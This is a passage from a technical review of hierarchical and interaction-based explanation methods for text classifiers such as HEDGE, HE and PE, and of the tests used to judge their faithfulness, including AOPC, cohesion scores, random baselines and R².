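In *PE*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) compared HEDGE with their own method of building hierarchies, using Yelp reviews with a listed average length of 256. HEDGE took 70.3 seconds per review on a single graphics card, which can process many masked texts at once, while PE took 2.2 seconds. PE's time covers building the hierarchy but not the training it needs beforehand. Part of that training uses sentences with parse trees, so PE is not a parser-free replacement for HEDGE.

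In *Hierarchical Explanations for Text Classification Models*, Nie, Xiao and colleagues (2024) address the same delay with a method called HETSG. They argue that people may stop using explanations that take too long. HETSG first finds an important position in the text and then determines the direction in which it interacts, so it doesn't go through all the word interactions. Nie and colleagues report that, across six datasets and three models, HETSG was more efficient than every method they compared it with and produced competitive explanations.

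### Hidden context at the lower levels

Fewer words are visible during scoring as HEDGE works down the hierarchy. At the top, a, b and their neighbours cover most or all of the text. Near the bottom, all of them may be single words, so at most four words are visible. This hides at least 16 words in a 20-word sentence and at least 252 in a 256-word review.

The small example shows the effect. The score for "never / fails" drops from 4.5 to 4 once HEDGE has separated "to" from "impress", because the nearest neighbour is then only "to", and padding replaces "impress". The drop makes no difference here because only one cut remains. In a longer text, an interaction that depends on a distant word could fall to zero, and HEDGE would then split a group of words that matters to the prediction.

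The changing context also makes the comparison between cuts less fair. In each round, HEDGE searches all spans for the cut with the lowest score. It may compare a cut through a long span, with most of the text visible, against a cut between two words, with almost everything else hidden. Sridhar and colleagues found that masking bias grows with the share of features hidden, so a difference between those two scores may come from the padding.

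Adding more neighbours would reduce the problem, but each extra span doubles the number of model calls, so four neighbouring spans need 64 calls per cut instead of 16. A check that needs fewer calls is to recompute the interactions of the last few groups HEDGE cut, with the rest of the text visible.

### A strong negative interaction is not a weak one

HEDGE's published rule is to split the text where the signed interaction score is lowest. Since −4 is lower than 0, HEDGE splits words with a strongly negative interaction before words that have no effect on each other.

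In an invented example, a model correctly labels the review "not good but moving" as positive. Alone, "not" scores 0, "good" scores 2 and "moving" scores 5, while "but" has no effect. The interaction between "not" and "good" is −4, so "not good" scores −2 and the whole review scores 3.

| First cut | Signed interaction | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| not / good but moving | −4 | 4 |
| not good / but moving | 0 | 0 |
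| not good but / moving | 0 | 0 |

The published rule separates "not" from "good" immediately, so "not good" never appears in the hierarchy. The reader sees a positive "good" and no sign that the model accounted for the negation. Splitting at the interaction with the lowest absolute value would keep the two words together.

Ju and colleagues raise this objection in an appendix to their 2022 paper. They point out that without an absolute value, HEDGE ignores interactions in which two groups reduce each other's contribution, and say this doesn't fit the definition of an interaction score.

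The sign depends on the predicted label, because v is the probability of that label. If the model had classified a review containing "not good" as negative, the same pair would have a positive interaction and would stay together. Chen and colleagues illustrate HEDGE with "a waste of good performance", a negative review in which "waste" turns "good" into evidence for the predicted label, so the rule works well there. It is most likely to fail on phrases that count against the prediction, which readers need to understand a mixed review or to find out why the model misclassified one.

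Scoring interactions with probabilities makes this worse. If two phrases each make a positive label nearly certain, their interaction is negative on the probability scale, even if their logits add up. HEDGE will tend to cut between them early, whatever else is in the text.

Users of the released program, UVa-NLP's *HEDGE*, can test for this with a few short mixed reviews like the invented one. The program saves the start and end of each span to a file, so they can check whether "not good" ever appears as a span. Changing the rule to use absolute values should take little work, but opposite interactions could still cancel.

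### A fragment on its own

HEDGE computes a phrase's margin with all the surrounding words removed, so the score is the same in any context, a property Jin and colleagues argue for. But a classifier trained on complete reviews may never have received an input like "fails" or "of good", so its output on such a fragment may not reflect how it uses those words in a sentence.

In an extreme case, Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM on full reviews and also on isolated words with reversed labels. It still classified full reviews accurately, but its outputs on phrases run alone were misleading. HEDGE would also give misleading scores for this LSTM, because it calculates its margin from those outputs.

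The margin also doesn't correct for the model's output on empty text. In the invented example, empty text has a logit of 0, so "to" correctly scores 0. If the classifier gave empty text a 70% probability of being positive, the empty text's margin would be 0.4, and words with no effect, such as "the" and "of", would also score 0.4 and look weakly positive. Subtracting the empty text's margin from every span's score removes this offset and takes one extra model call.

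### How well the word scores identify important words

Chen and colleagues tested HEDGE on three classifiers: an LSTM, BERT and a convolutional network (CNN), which reads short windows of neighbouring words. They used single sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset) and full reviews (IMDB). The baselines included hiding one word at a time, LIME and several ways of estimating Shapley values.

One of their measures was AOPC. The other was the log-odds score, which masks the top r% of words and averages the logarithm of the change in probability:

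log-odds(r) = (1/N) Σᵢ log [p(ŷᵢ | xᵢ with its top r% masked) / p(ŷᵢ | xᵢ)].

In the invented phrase, HEDGE gives "impress" the highest word score. Masking it lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.73, for a log-odds score of −0.26, where lower is better. Hiding one word at a time ranks "never" highest instead, and masking "never" gives a score of −1.26.

HEDGE generally had the best AOPC and log-odds scores, but hiding one word at a time beat it in some cases. Chen and colleagues suspected that this method benefits from resembling the test, since both measure the effect of removing words. Ju, Zhang and colleagues likewise warn in the published version of their work, *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection* (2023), that AOPC tends to favour methods based on erasing words.

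The AOPC and log-odds results support the margin as a way of scoring words, but they don't test how HEDGE uses interactions to choose its cuts. Both metrics used the word scores at the bottom of the hierarchy, and every possible hierarchy ends in the same single words, each scored by running the model on that word alone. Cutting the text at random would therefore have given exactly the same results.

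Other researchers have found a smaller advantage. Ju and colleagues compared methods on BERT, using SST and MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They removed the top 10% or 20% of words, by padding or deletion, and let the hierarchical methods select whole groups as well as words. The averages, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Average AOPC |
|---|---|
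| ACD | 47.9 |
| Hiding one word at a time | 52.5 |
| L-Shapley | 53.5 |
| HEDGE | 54.7 |
| LIME | 62.5 |

HEDGE beat hiding one word at a time by 2.2 points, but was slightly behind it on SST with 10% of the words deleted. LIME's average was only 56.2 in the 2022 version, while the other four averages were the same in both versions. LIME's result evidently depends on how researchers set it up, and the 2023 version specifies 2,000 samples per text.

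HEDGE's results vary widely between papers. With the top 10% of words padded, Ju and colleagues measured a fall of 34.3 points on SST, while Chen, Li and colleagues measured 8.4 points on Rotten Tomatoes, the collection from which SST took its sentences. Both teams used BERT. When the words were deleted instead, the falls were 34.0 and 8.7 points. Differences in the trained models could explain some of this, but a fourfold gap suggests that the two teams ran the method or the test differently. Both describe HEDGE as relying on random sampling, but the published formula with two neighbours goes through all four contexts and involves no sampling. AOPC values for HEDGE are therefore comparable only within one paper.

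### Testing the spans

Chen and colleagues introduced the cohesion score to test whether the words in a span belong together. They take an important span from a text, remove its words, and put them back one at a time at random positions among the others. If the model relied on the phrase, the probability of its original prediction should fall. With Q scattered versions of each of N texts,

cohesion = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Q) Σ_q [p(ŷᵢ | xᵢ) − p(ŷᵢ | scattered version q of xᵢ)].

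If scattering "never" and "fails" lowered the probability from 0.95 to 0.60 in one version and to 0.80 in another, the cohesion score for that text would be (0.35 + 0.15)/2 = 0.25.

On the LSTM, where both methods could run, HEDGE had higher cohesion scores than ACD. HEDGE's scores were much higher on BERT than on the other two networks, reaching 0.124 on SST. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that BERT uses context more. Unlike AOPC, the cohesion score depends on where HEDGE cuts the text, so it is the only one of the three automatic measures that supports the hierarchy itself.

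The cohesion score is still an indirect measure, because it depends on word order, while φ measures the effect of removing words. A model that ignored word order could have a strong interaction between "never" and "fails" but a cohesion score of exactly zero. Scattering a long phrase also disrupts the rest of the sentence more than scattering a short one, so a method that picks longer spans has an advantage. Scattering a random phrase of the same length would show how much of the fall comes from disruption alone. This matters most for BERT, which may react to any disorder in the text. Zhang and colleagues later measured a much smaller fall for HEDGE with BERT on the same dataset, so the size of the effect is as uncertain as the AOPC results.

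### Cutting down or merging up

Chen and colleagues prefer splitting to merging because merging starts at the bottom of the hierarchy, where they expect the scores to be least accurate, and carries the errors upward. Splitting first divides the text into two large spans. The least reliable splits come last, when a mistake affects only a few words.

Their evidence is the one sentence on which merging failed to form "waste of good". That failure may have a simpler cause than accumulated errors, which is that "of" separates "waste" from "good" and probably interacts little with either. A method that scores only neighbouring groups would then find no strong interaction to justify the first merge, even if all its scores were exact. Splitting avoids the problem because any cut between "waste" and "good" breaks their interaction.

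Splitting is also vulnerable to early errors. The first cut in a 20-word sentence is made at the lowest of 19 scores, each of which comes from one discrete derivative with no averaging over contexts. If noise puts that cut between "never" and "fails", the two words never share a group smaller than the whole text. With merging, an early mistake can instead spoil a short phrase, and the division into large sections comes last. In Zhang and colleagues' test on artificial functions, merging recovered nearly twice as many of the known groups as HEDGE. This is broader evidence than a single example sentence, and it favours merging with a good joining score.

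Splitting has an advantage when a reader wants only the broad structure of a text, because it finds the large sections first and can stop there. The first ten cuts of a 100-word review take at most 15,120 calls, about a fifth of the maximum for the full hierarchy. HEDGE also makes these cuts with more text visible than it has for later ones.

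## Grouping words that are not next to each other

HEDGE and the merging methods all follow the connecting rule, so every group is an unbroken stretch of text. Ju and colleagues argue that this rule hides combinations of words that models rely on.

### The argument over the connecting rule

Their first reason is that attention in transformers compares every token with every other token in parallel, so the first and last words of a text can affect each other as directly as two neighbours can. This shows that distant interactions are possible, but not that they are common. Singhvi and colleagues found that closeness in the text had the strongest influence on how much two tokens interacted.

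The second reason is that many tasks require a model to combine separate parts of the input. In Ju and colleagues' example from natural language inference, the task in the MNLI dataset, one sentence describes a buffet as "available" and the other contains "has a buffet". The model predicts that one sentence follows from the other, and the key combination is "available" with "has a". Under the connecting rule, these words share a group only once the group covers the whole input. The same problem can occur within a single sentence. In "the band's courage in the face of official repression is inspiring", any unbroken group that contains "courage" and "inspiring" also contains "repression".

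Allowing only unbroken phrases makes the groups easier to read and leaves far fewer possible groups. *ToxiTrace* (2026), a method for explaining why a classifier flags Chinese text as toxic, looks for unbroken phrases because picking the highest-scoring tokens often leaves readers with fragments. Ju and colleagues accept that the rule suits human reading habits. Without it, they can't draw their hierarchy as a tree over the sentence, so at each level they show only the newly formed group and its score.

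A small study in *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) supports the value of readable pieces. Ten people divided prompts into phrases by hand, and a version of SHAP then scored each phrase. Four machine-learning experts preferred the hand-made divisions to those of two automatic methods 64% of the time. But readable pieces that act together don't have to be next to each other. In one *CafGa* example, a model decides whether to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who won't eat raw meat. The answer depends on combining two readable phrases that are several sentences apart.

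### HE: merging the strongest pair at any distance

Ju and colleagues' own method, HE, starts with single words, scores every pair of groups, merges the pair with the strongest interaction, and repeats until one group remains. It can use any attribution method A that gives a score to a group of words. The interaction between groups a and b is

φ(a, b) = |A(a) − A(a, with b hidden)| + |A(b) − A(b, with a hidden)|.

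In the buffet example, LIME gives a high score to "Buffet" in one sentence. That score drops sharply when HE hides "buffet" in the other sentence, so HE merges the two words.

The simplest choice for A is leave-one-out, the familiar method of hiding one word at a time, extended to groups. If N is the full text, then

A(a) = v(N) − v(N − a)

A(a, with b hidden) = v(N − b) − v(N − a − b).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

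v(N) − v(N − a) − v(N − b) + v(N − a − b).

This is the discrete derivative of the two groups with all other words visible. Swapping a and b doesn't change it, so the two terms of φ are equal, and HE's score is twice the absolute value of the derivative. The doubling doesn't change which pair comes first.

For "never fails to impress", with "to" left out, the first round is:

| Pair | Calculation | Derivative | HE score |
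|---|---|---|---|
| never, fails | 3 − (−1) − 1 + 2 | 5 | 10 |
| never, impress | 3 − (−1) − 1 − 2 | 1 | 2 |
| fails, impress | 3 − 1 − 1 − 1 | 0 | 0 |

HE merges "never" and "fails". The leave-one-out scores are 4 for "never", 2 for "fails", 2 for "impress", 1 for "never fails" and 3 for the whole phrase. These scores measure how much the output would drop without each word or group, so reading them as sentiment would be a mistake. "Fails" has a positive score even though it lowers the output when it appears alone, and "never fails" scores lower than either word in it.

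HE avoids two problems that HEDGE has. Because HE uses absolute values, it merges "not" and "good" first in "not good but moving", whereas HEDGE separates them first. HE can also group "not" with "bad" in "not so much bad as bland" and leave out "so much".

Ju and colleagues present the leave-one-out algebra as proof that HEDGE's score is a special case of theirs. Apart from an absolute value and a factor of two, this is true of HEDGE's first cut, where the two parts make up the whole text. For later cuts, HEDGE hides distant text and averages over several contexts, so the scores can differ.

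Keeping all other words visible makes the masked texts more natural, but HE can then miss interactions between redundant parts of the text. If three sentences each contain the answer to a question, hiding any two of them leaves the output unchanged. Every pair then has an interaction of zero, so there is no basis for grouping the three sentences first.

### What HE costs

HE scores n(n − 1)/2 pairs before the first merge. After each merge, it scores only the pairs that include the new group. This totals (n − 1)² pairs, close to Ju and colleagues' estimate of about n² attributions. If the program stores every output, each pair takes one new model call, with both groups hidden. With leave-one-out, the full hierarchy therefore takes 1 + n + (n − 1)² calls.

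| Words | HE with leave-one-out | HEDGE, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 382 | 3,040 |
| 100 | 9,902 | 79,200 |
| 256 | 65,282 | 522,240 |

HE considers many more pairs than HEDGE but makes about an eighth as many model calls, because it measures each pair in one context instead of four and reuses most of the outputs. A text of 1,000 words still takes nearly a million calls, or 28 hours at ten calls a second. Boyle and colleagues note that both methods handle long inputs poorly.

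The LIME version of HE runs the model on 2,000 masked texts at the start and makes no further calls. To measure a score "with b hidden", it refits LIME's linear formula using only the samples in which b was already hidden. Each refit leaves out about half the samples, but Ju and colleagues found that drawing new samples would have made the scores unstable. They stopped this version after ten levels to save computation.

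### Results and two controls

Ju and colleagues tested HE in the same BERT experiments as HEDGE. The table gives the average AOPC scores, in percentage points, separately for short film reviews (SST-2) and sentence pairs (MNLI).

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACD | 35.1 | 60.6 | 47.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 38.7 | 66.3 | 52.5 |
| HEDGE | 39.8 | 69.6 | 54.7 |
| LIME | 48.0 | 77.1 | 62.5 |
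| HE with leave-one-out | 50.5 | 76.6 | 63.6 |
| HE with LIME | 52.6 | 84.3 | 68.5 |

HE improved on both of the methods it was built from, but the leave-one-out version was barely better than plain LIME overall, and slightly worse on MNLI. If most of the gain came from joining words across sentences, it should be larger on MNLI, which always involves two sentences, than on SST-2. The LIME version did gain more on MNLI (about 7 points, compared with 5 on SST-2), but the leave-one-out version gained less (about 10, compared with 12).

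Scores from different levels of HE with LIME come from separate fits and aren't comparable, so Ju and colleagues evaluated each level separately and reported the best. To compensate, they reported the best of ten runs for plain LIME, which probably explains much of the rise in its score from 56.2 in the preprint. Scores probably vary more across ten levels of a hierarchy than across ten runs of one procedure, so reporting the best may still have favored HE.

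The leave-one-out version has a different advantage, because AOPC favours methods based on removing words. Trying more groups might therefore be enough to raise AOPC, even if the groups were meaningless. Ju and colleagues tested this by merging groups at random as a control. This helped slightly on SST-2 and hardly at all on MNLI, so the choice of groups matters.

A second control uses HE's interaction score but merges only neighbouring groups. It did better than random merging and plain leave-one-out, but worse than unrestricted HE on both datasets. This is the most direct evidence against the connecting rule, because the rule is the only difference between the two versions. The evidence comes from one BERT model per dataset and a single measure, and it doesn't show whether people can use the scattered groups. Ju and colleagues ran no study of readers, because they thought a reliable one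 would have to be larger than they could afford.

### PE: building a tree from distances

PE, the fast method of Chen, Li and colleagues, also joins distant words, but it selects them partly by their positions in a hyperbolic space. The room in such a space grows exponentially with distance from the centre. The number of branches in a tree can grow the same way, so a tree fits into this space with little distortion.

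PE uses two learned matrices to project BERT's internal vector for each word into the space. Chen, Li and colleagues train the first so that each text lies close to a point representing its label. They train the second on the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed sentences, so that the squared distance between two words matches the number of steps between them in the grammatical tree. Under this second matrix, a word's squared distance from the centre also matches its depth in the tree.

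The cost of joining words a and b is

e(a, b) = −A(a, b) + α₁ · d₁(a, b) + ½α₂ · [d₂(a) + d₂(b)],

where A(a, b) is the fall in the output when both words are hidden, d₁ is their distance in the first space, and d₂ is a word's distance from the centre of the second. PE joins the pair with the lowest cost and continues upward. The procedure resembles the standard way of finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects all the points.

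A(a, b) measures the pair's total effect without subtracting each word's own effect. In the invented phrase, hiding "never" and "fails" lowers the output by 1, hiding "fails" and "impress" lowers it by 4, and hiding "never" and "impress" lowers it by 5. With both distance terms switched off, PE would join "never" and "impress" first, although their interaction is only 1.

The distance terms could correct this, but they add information that doesn't come from the prediction. For the question "What is the temperature at the center of the earth?", turning on the grammar term brought "center" into a group that had contained "the, temperature, the, earth". But a trained matrix can extract grammar from BERT's vectors whether or not the classifier uses that grammar.

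Once the matrices are trained, PE is also much faster than HE. On the Yelp reviews, HE took 16.2 seconds per text with leave-one-out and 20.4 with LIME, which is about seven and nine times as long as PE took.

The accuracy results are harder to accept. Chen, Li and colleagues deleted the top 10% of words from Rotten Tomatoes reviews and report an AOPC of 30.4 for PE and 6.2 for HE with leave-one-out, which put HE below HEDGE. Ju and colleagues measured 42.9 for the same version of HE on SST-2, which comes from the same collection, and found it better than HEDGE. PE's word scores also rely mainly on leave-one-out, since removing leave-one-out lowered its results the most in Chen, Li and colleagues' own test. PE's fivefold lead over another method based on leave-one-out suggests that the two methods ran under different conditions.

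As with HEDGE, this test used only the word scores, so it didn't evaluate the tree. Chen, Li and colleagues rely on examples to evaluate the tree. In a positive review of *My Big Fat Greek Wedding*, PE grouped "delightful", "out" and "humor", while HE grouped "stereotypes", "in" and "delightful". They prefer PE's group because it fits the positive label better. But if BERT combined "stereotypes" with "delightful", HE's explanation is more accurate.

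### Pairs of phrases from a graph

*Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) presents a method that pairs phrases. The words within each phrase must be adjacent, but the two phrases can be far apart. The method applies to inputs with two parts, such as a claim and the evidence for it, and produces a ranked list of phrase pairs instead of a hierarchy.

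The method first builds a graph in which each token is a node and links run only between the two parts. The weight of a link is the attention between its two tokens, taken from whichever attention head in the last layer matters most to the classifier. The Louvain algorithm, a standard tool for analysing social networks, then divides the tokens into communities with strong links inside them and weak links between them. In its basic form, it looks for a division with high modularity,

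Q = Σ [w/m − (d/2m)²], summed over the communities,

where w is the total weight of the links inside a community, m is the total weight of all links, and d is the sum of the link weights attached to the community's tokens. The algorithm starts with each token in its own community, moves tokens one at a time whenever this raises Q, then treats each community as a single node and repeats.

One of Ray Choudhury and colleagues' examples pairs "Two women are running" with "Two men are walking". The weights used here are invented, with 4 between "women" and "men", 3 between "running" and "walking", and 1 between "women" and "walking". Putting all four words in one community gives Q = 0. Separating "women, men" from "running, walking" gives Q = 7/8 − (9/16)² − (7/16)² = 0.37, so the algorithm selects two communities, each containing one contrast between the sentences.

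Neighbouring tokens in the same community then form a phrase. The method pairs each phrase from one part with each phrase from the other, and scores each pair by adding up the link weights between them. *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights instead, which stops long phrases from scoring highly just because they contain more tokens.

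Attention shows where information can flow between tokens, but a high weight between two tokens doesn't mean that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Ray Choudhury and colleagues note that the graph can use other token interaction scores. One option for short inputs is the absolute discrete derivative, which would base the groups directly on v(S).

Three annotators marked phrase pairs in each of 7,071 inference and fact-checking examples to show which phrases people connect. They could see a parse but didn't have to follow it, because units of meaning don't always match grammatical phrases. Six BERT-type models generally depended more on the short phrase pairs that people marked as relevant than on randomly chosen pairs. For longer phrases in the fact-checking data, the models mostly depended more on the random pairs, probably because the marked phrases contained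 many unnecessary words.

The automatically extracted Louvain pairs had mixed results. Keeping only the top three pairs preserved the models' predictions better than keeping the baseline pairs, in which at least one phrase was random. But removing the top three changed the predictions less than removing the baseline pairs. The Louvain pairs often contained enough evidence for the prediction, but so did the text that remained without them.

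### Phrase pairs compared with single tokens

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares single tokens, token pairs and Louvain phrase pairs in 12 settings, which combine two datasets, two models (BERT and BART) and three ways of calculating the scores. Phrase pairs contain more words than single tokens, which would favour them in some tests, so the study matches the number of tokens shown by each type of explanation.

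When the rest of the text was hidden, phrase pairs preserved the prediction best in 7 of the 12 comparisons, and single tokens did in 3. When the explanation was removed to see whether the prediction changed, single tokens did best in 7 comparisons, token pairs in 5 and phrase pairs in none. Sun and colleagues suggest that complete phrases include words that help a reader but don't affect the model.

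Phrase pairs were also the most useful for predicting a model's behaviour, with the best results in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The test used a second model instead of people, and trained it to reproduce the first model's outputs from texts with the explanation marked. Earlier research had found that results from this kind of test track results from people.

Whether phrase pairs agree better with human annotations depends on the scores used and on how agreement is measured. For BERT on inference, with attention scores, phrase pairs scored 57.4 for matching the connections people had marked, against 37.0 for token pairs. With Shapley scores, phrase pairs reached only 30.2, below the 33.8 for random phrase pairs. When Sun and colleagues checked only whether the explanations highlighted the right tokens, phrase pairs had little advantage. With attention scores, they scored 78.3, against 77.6 for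 single tokens and 77.0 for random phrases.

The best type of explanation also depends on the task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun's 2026 doctoral thesis, summarises experiments by Yuan and colleagues, who used single tokens, token pairs and phrase pairs to guide a model in writing its own explanations. Token pairs and phrase pairs improved the faithfulness of the written explanations more than single tokens did for inference, which requires comparing two sentences, but single tokens worked best for choosing which of two statements makes sense.

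The thesis also describes CLUE, a method that uses phrase pairs to help language models explain why they are uncertain about a claim. One version steers the model's attention towards the extracted phrases, and the other only lists them in the prompt. The steered explanations were more faithful, but people found the prompted ones more helpful. Sun suggests that the extracted phrases can be too fragmentary and leave out context readers need. This is a milder form of the objection to HE's scattered words.

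## Testing whether the explanation is true to the model

A faithful explanation matches what the model does, and a plausible one makes sense to a reader. An explanation can be one without the other. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* describes a BERT model trained to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage. When researchers blanked out the questions, the model kept its original answer 64% of the time. A faithful explanation of those unchanged answers would give the question very little weight, and most readers would assume the explanation was wrong.

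Researchers test an explanation by checking whether it predicts what happens when the input changes, because they can't look up the model's real reasons and compare. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets two conditions for faithfulness. The explanation's scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered changes of that kind. Most input masks fail the second condition for the models people use. Because the first condition applies to a stated set of changes, an explanation can be faithful for one set and unfaithful for another.

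Some tests are too easy to pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that one measure checks only whether the scores add up to the model's output, so any method designed to make them add up passes. SHAP passes for "never fails to impress", even though its scores for that phrase have an R² below 0.

### Deletion tests favour methods that resemble them

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* argues that AOPC, which removes the top-scored words, is itself an attribution method. When it removes only one word, it is the same as leave-one-out. A good AOPC score may therefore mean only that two attribution methods agree. Chen and colleagues suspected this when leave-one-out beat HEDGE in some of their tests.

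An experiment on BERT's predictions for film reviews supports this. It compares leave-one-out, HEDGE and Marg, which replaces a word with alternatives suggested by a second BERT model. Higher scores are better in every row, but the rows use different scales.

| Test | Leave-one-out | HEDGE | Marg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the top-scored words | 0.541 | 0.466 | 0.477 |
| Replace the top-scored words with BERT's suggestions | 0.378 | 0.324 | 0.391 |
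| Pad the low-scored words | 0.935 | 0.978 | 0.928 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles it, so anyone who reports only one row can choose which method looks best. The researchers designed the last test to suit HEDGE, which scores a phrase by padding everything else. They conclude that nobody should use such tests to compare methods. That seems too strong, because each row correctly measures how BERT responds to one kind of altered text, and a method that scored best on all three would have a good claim to be the best.

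### Comparing with random words

Removing words nearly always damages a prediction, so a large drop after removing the words an explanation picked doesn't show that they were the right ones. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compare each explanation with random sets of words of the same size. They keep the top-scored 20% of words, remove or replace the rest, and measure how much of the prediction remains.

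In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty text a score of 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so the two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the signal. If they do better than 46 of 50 random sets of words, their win rate is 92%. Replacing the other words with words from unrelated texts, instead of deleting them, lowers the preserved signal to 39% and the win rate to 68%.

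A win rate of 92% is weak evidence for a single text, because Basu and Chakraborty's formula gives a p-value of (1 + 4)/51, or about 0.10. They average over 500 texts per dataset, which makes their overall results much more reliable.

They tested word scores based on attention and on gradients (the output's sensitivity to small changes in each token) in seven language models on four English tasks. For Llama 3.2 on natural language inference, attention scores had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. On long film reviews, the win rate was higher with replacement (91.8%) than with deletion (71.3%), probably because deleting most of a long review leaves very little normal text. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method did worse than random words. Most of those 18 were within ten points of the 50% expected by chance, so "no better than random"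 describes them more fairly than "misleading".

A separate comparison used larger models and treated reasoning steps as the units. In 44% of cases, the ordinary removal score and the test against random sets gave different results on whether an explanation was faithful, and in nearly all of these the removal score was more favourable. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on film reviews, the removal score was 0.86 out of 1, but the explanation beat only 20% of the random sets.

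Sun and colleagues also compared single tokens, token pairs and phrase pairs with a random baseline. Single tokens consistently beat it. Token pairs based on integrated gradients, another gradient method, mostly did worse than random tokens when the test removed them. On the fact-checking data, neither kind of pair reliably beat random choices when the test kept them and hid everything else. Interaction methods therefore need a random baseline at least as much as ordinary word scores.

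### Interactions change the highest possible score

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that the best possible AOPC depends on how the model combines words. Their version removes every word, one at a time, and averages the fall in the model's output over all the steps. They compare two artificial models, each with four words. The first outputs 0.7 if either of the first two words is present, plus 0.3 if either of the last two is present. The second adds 0.7 only if both of the first two words are present, and 0.3 only if both of the last two are.

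| Model | Worst order of removal | Best order of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Either word of a pair is enough | 0.325 | 0.600 |
| Both words of a pair are necessary | 0.650 | 0.925 |

The worst possible explanation of the second model scores higher than the best possible explanation of the first. The highest possible score also differs between real language models, and on one dataset it averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. So a higher AOPC for HEDGE on one model than on another is not evidence that it explains that model better.

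Edin and colleagues correct for this by rescaling each score:

(AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible).

Finding the exact limits requires considering every order in which the words can be removed, and 12 words have 479 million orders. For longer texts, researchers use beam search, which keeps only the most promising orders at each step. Two explanations of the same prediction have the same limits, so researchers can compare their scores without rescaling.

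### Why a random hierarchy is the right control

For a text of n words, a word list gives n scores and a hierarchy gives 2n − 1. The extra groups make it more likely that one will score highly in a deletion test, even if the grouping is meaningless. Deleting a larger group also removes more text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that such tests can be unfair when methods remove different amounts of information, and adjusts the scores for the expected loss.

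Even when the deleted groups have the same number of words, a deletion test can rank hierarchies wrongly, because it measures a group's total effect instead of the interaction between its words. In the invented phrase, hiding "never" and "impress" lowers the output more than hiding any other pair, and hiding "never" and "fails" lowers it least. Suppose a test removes the first pair that each hierarchy forms. A hierarchy that correctly starts with "never" and "fails" gets the worst score, while one that merges words at random has a one in three chance of starting with "never" and "impress" and getting the best score.

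A fair test compares the hierarchy with random ones that use the same scoring rule and group sizes. If the original follows the connecting rule, the random ones should too. Ju and colleagues found that random merging gave a small gain on short film reviews. They suspect that a random group is more likely to contain a meaningful combination when the text is short, so comparing with random hierarchies matters most for single sentences.

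Comparing the real hierarchy with random ones takes little computation if the method scores a phrase with one model call. A 20-word sentence has 210 unbroken stretches of words, and a researcher can score each one once and reuse the scores for any number of random hierarchies. The researcher can then rank the real hierarchy among 50 random ones, as Basu and Chakraborty do with sets of words.

### A high R² can hide errors near the full text

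R² has a different weakness. Nearly all the random masks used to calculate it hide about half the text, but the reader wants to understand the model's answer to the whole text.

In an invented prompt of 20 sentences, each visible sentence raises the model's output by 1. Ten of the sentences each give one figure in a sum. If all ten are visible, the model can compute the total, which raises the output by another 10. The output for the full prompt is 30.

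An explanation that gives each sentence a score of 1 and reports no interactions is wrong only when all ten figures are visible, which happens for one random mask in 1,024. Its R² over all masks is 0.98. If a researcher tests it on 1,000 random masks, there is a 38% chance that none of them leaves all ten figures visible, and R² is then exactly 1.

Near the full text, the explanation fails badly:

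| Sentences hidden | Model's output | Explanation's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 30 | 20 |
| one of the ten figures | 19 | 19 |
| one of the other sentences | 29 | 19 |

Over the 20 masks that hide a single sentence, the squared errors add up to 1,000 and the squared distances from the average output add up to 500. R² is therefore 1 − 1,000/500 = −1. Finding this takes only 21 model calls, including one for the full prompt.

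The example is extreme because the interaction involves ten sentences. Two sentences would both be visible in a quarter of random masks, so missing a strong interaction between them would noticeably lower R². R² is most likely to overlook interactions in large groups and effects that appear only when the text is nearly complete. It helps to report R² separately for masks that hide one feature, a tenth of the features and half of them.

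Methods that fit a formula close to the original text have the opposite problem, because the fit may hold only in the neighbourhood the researcher chose. Tsang and colleagues tried four neighbourhood widths for each real model and reported the width at which Mahé fit worst. This was a good precaution, since reporting the best width would have made the method look more reliable than it was.

### Planting an interaction and looking for it

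Nobody knows the right list of interactions for a real text, so researchers can build a model whose interactions they already know. The simplest way is to use an artificial function, as in the detection tests of Mahé. Tsang and colleagues planted an interacting pair at two strengths, x₁x₂ and 10x₁x₂. They trained boosted trees, an ordinary neural network and an LSTM on the functions, then counted how often each detection method ranked the planted group first.

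This approach assumes that the trained model has learned the function. If it hasn't, a method could fail the test by describing the model correctly. In their 2021 review, Singh and colleagues therefore say that the model should predict new data almost perfectly before anyone uses it to judge an explanation. They also call simulation a weaker check than real-world evidence, because its value depends on how well it resembles reality.

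The artificial-language models of Jumelet and Zuidema met this condition. In the simplest language, a string is valid exactly when its first two symbols are the same, so the only interaction to find is between those two. Jumelet and Zuidema ranked each symbol's interactions with all the others and scaled the rank of the correct interaction from 0 to 1. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5.

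The table shows how the scores for an LSTM depended on what replaced the hidden symbols.

| Method | All zeros | Symbols from valid strings | Symbols from invalid strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
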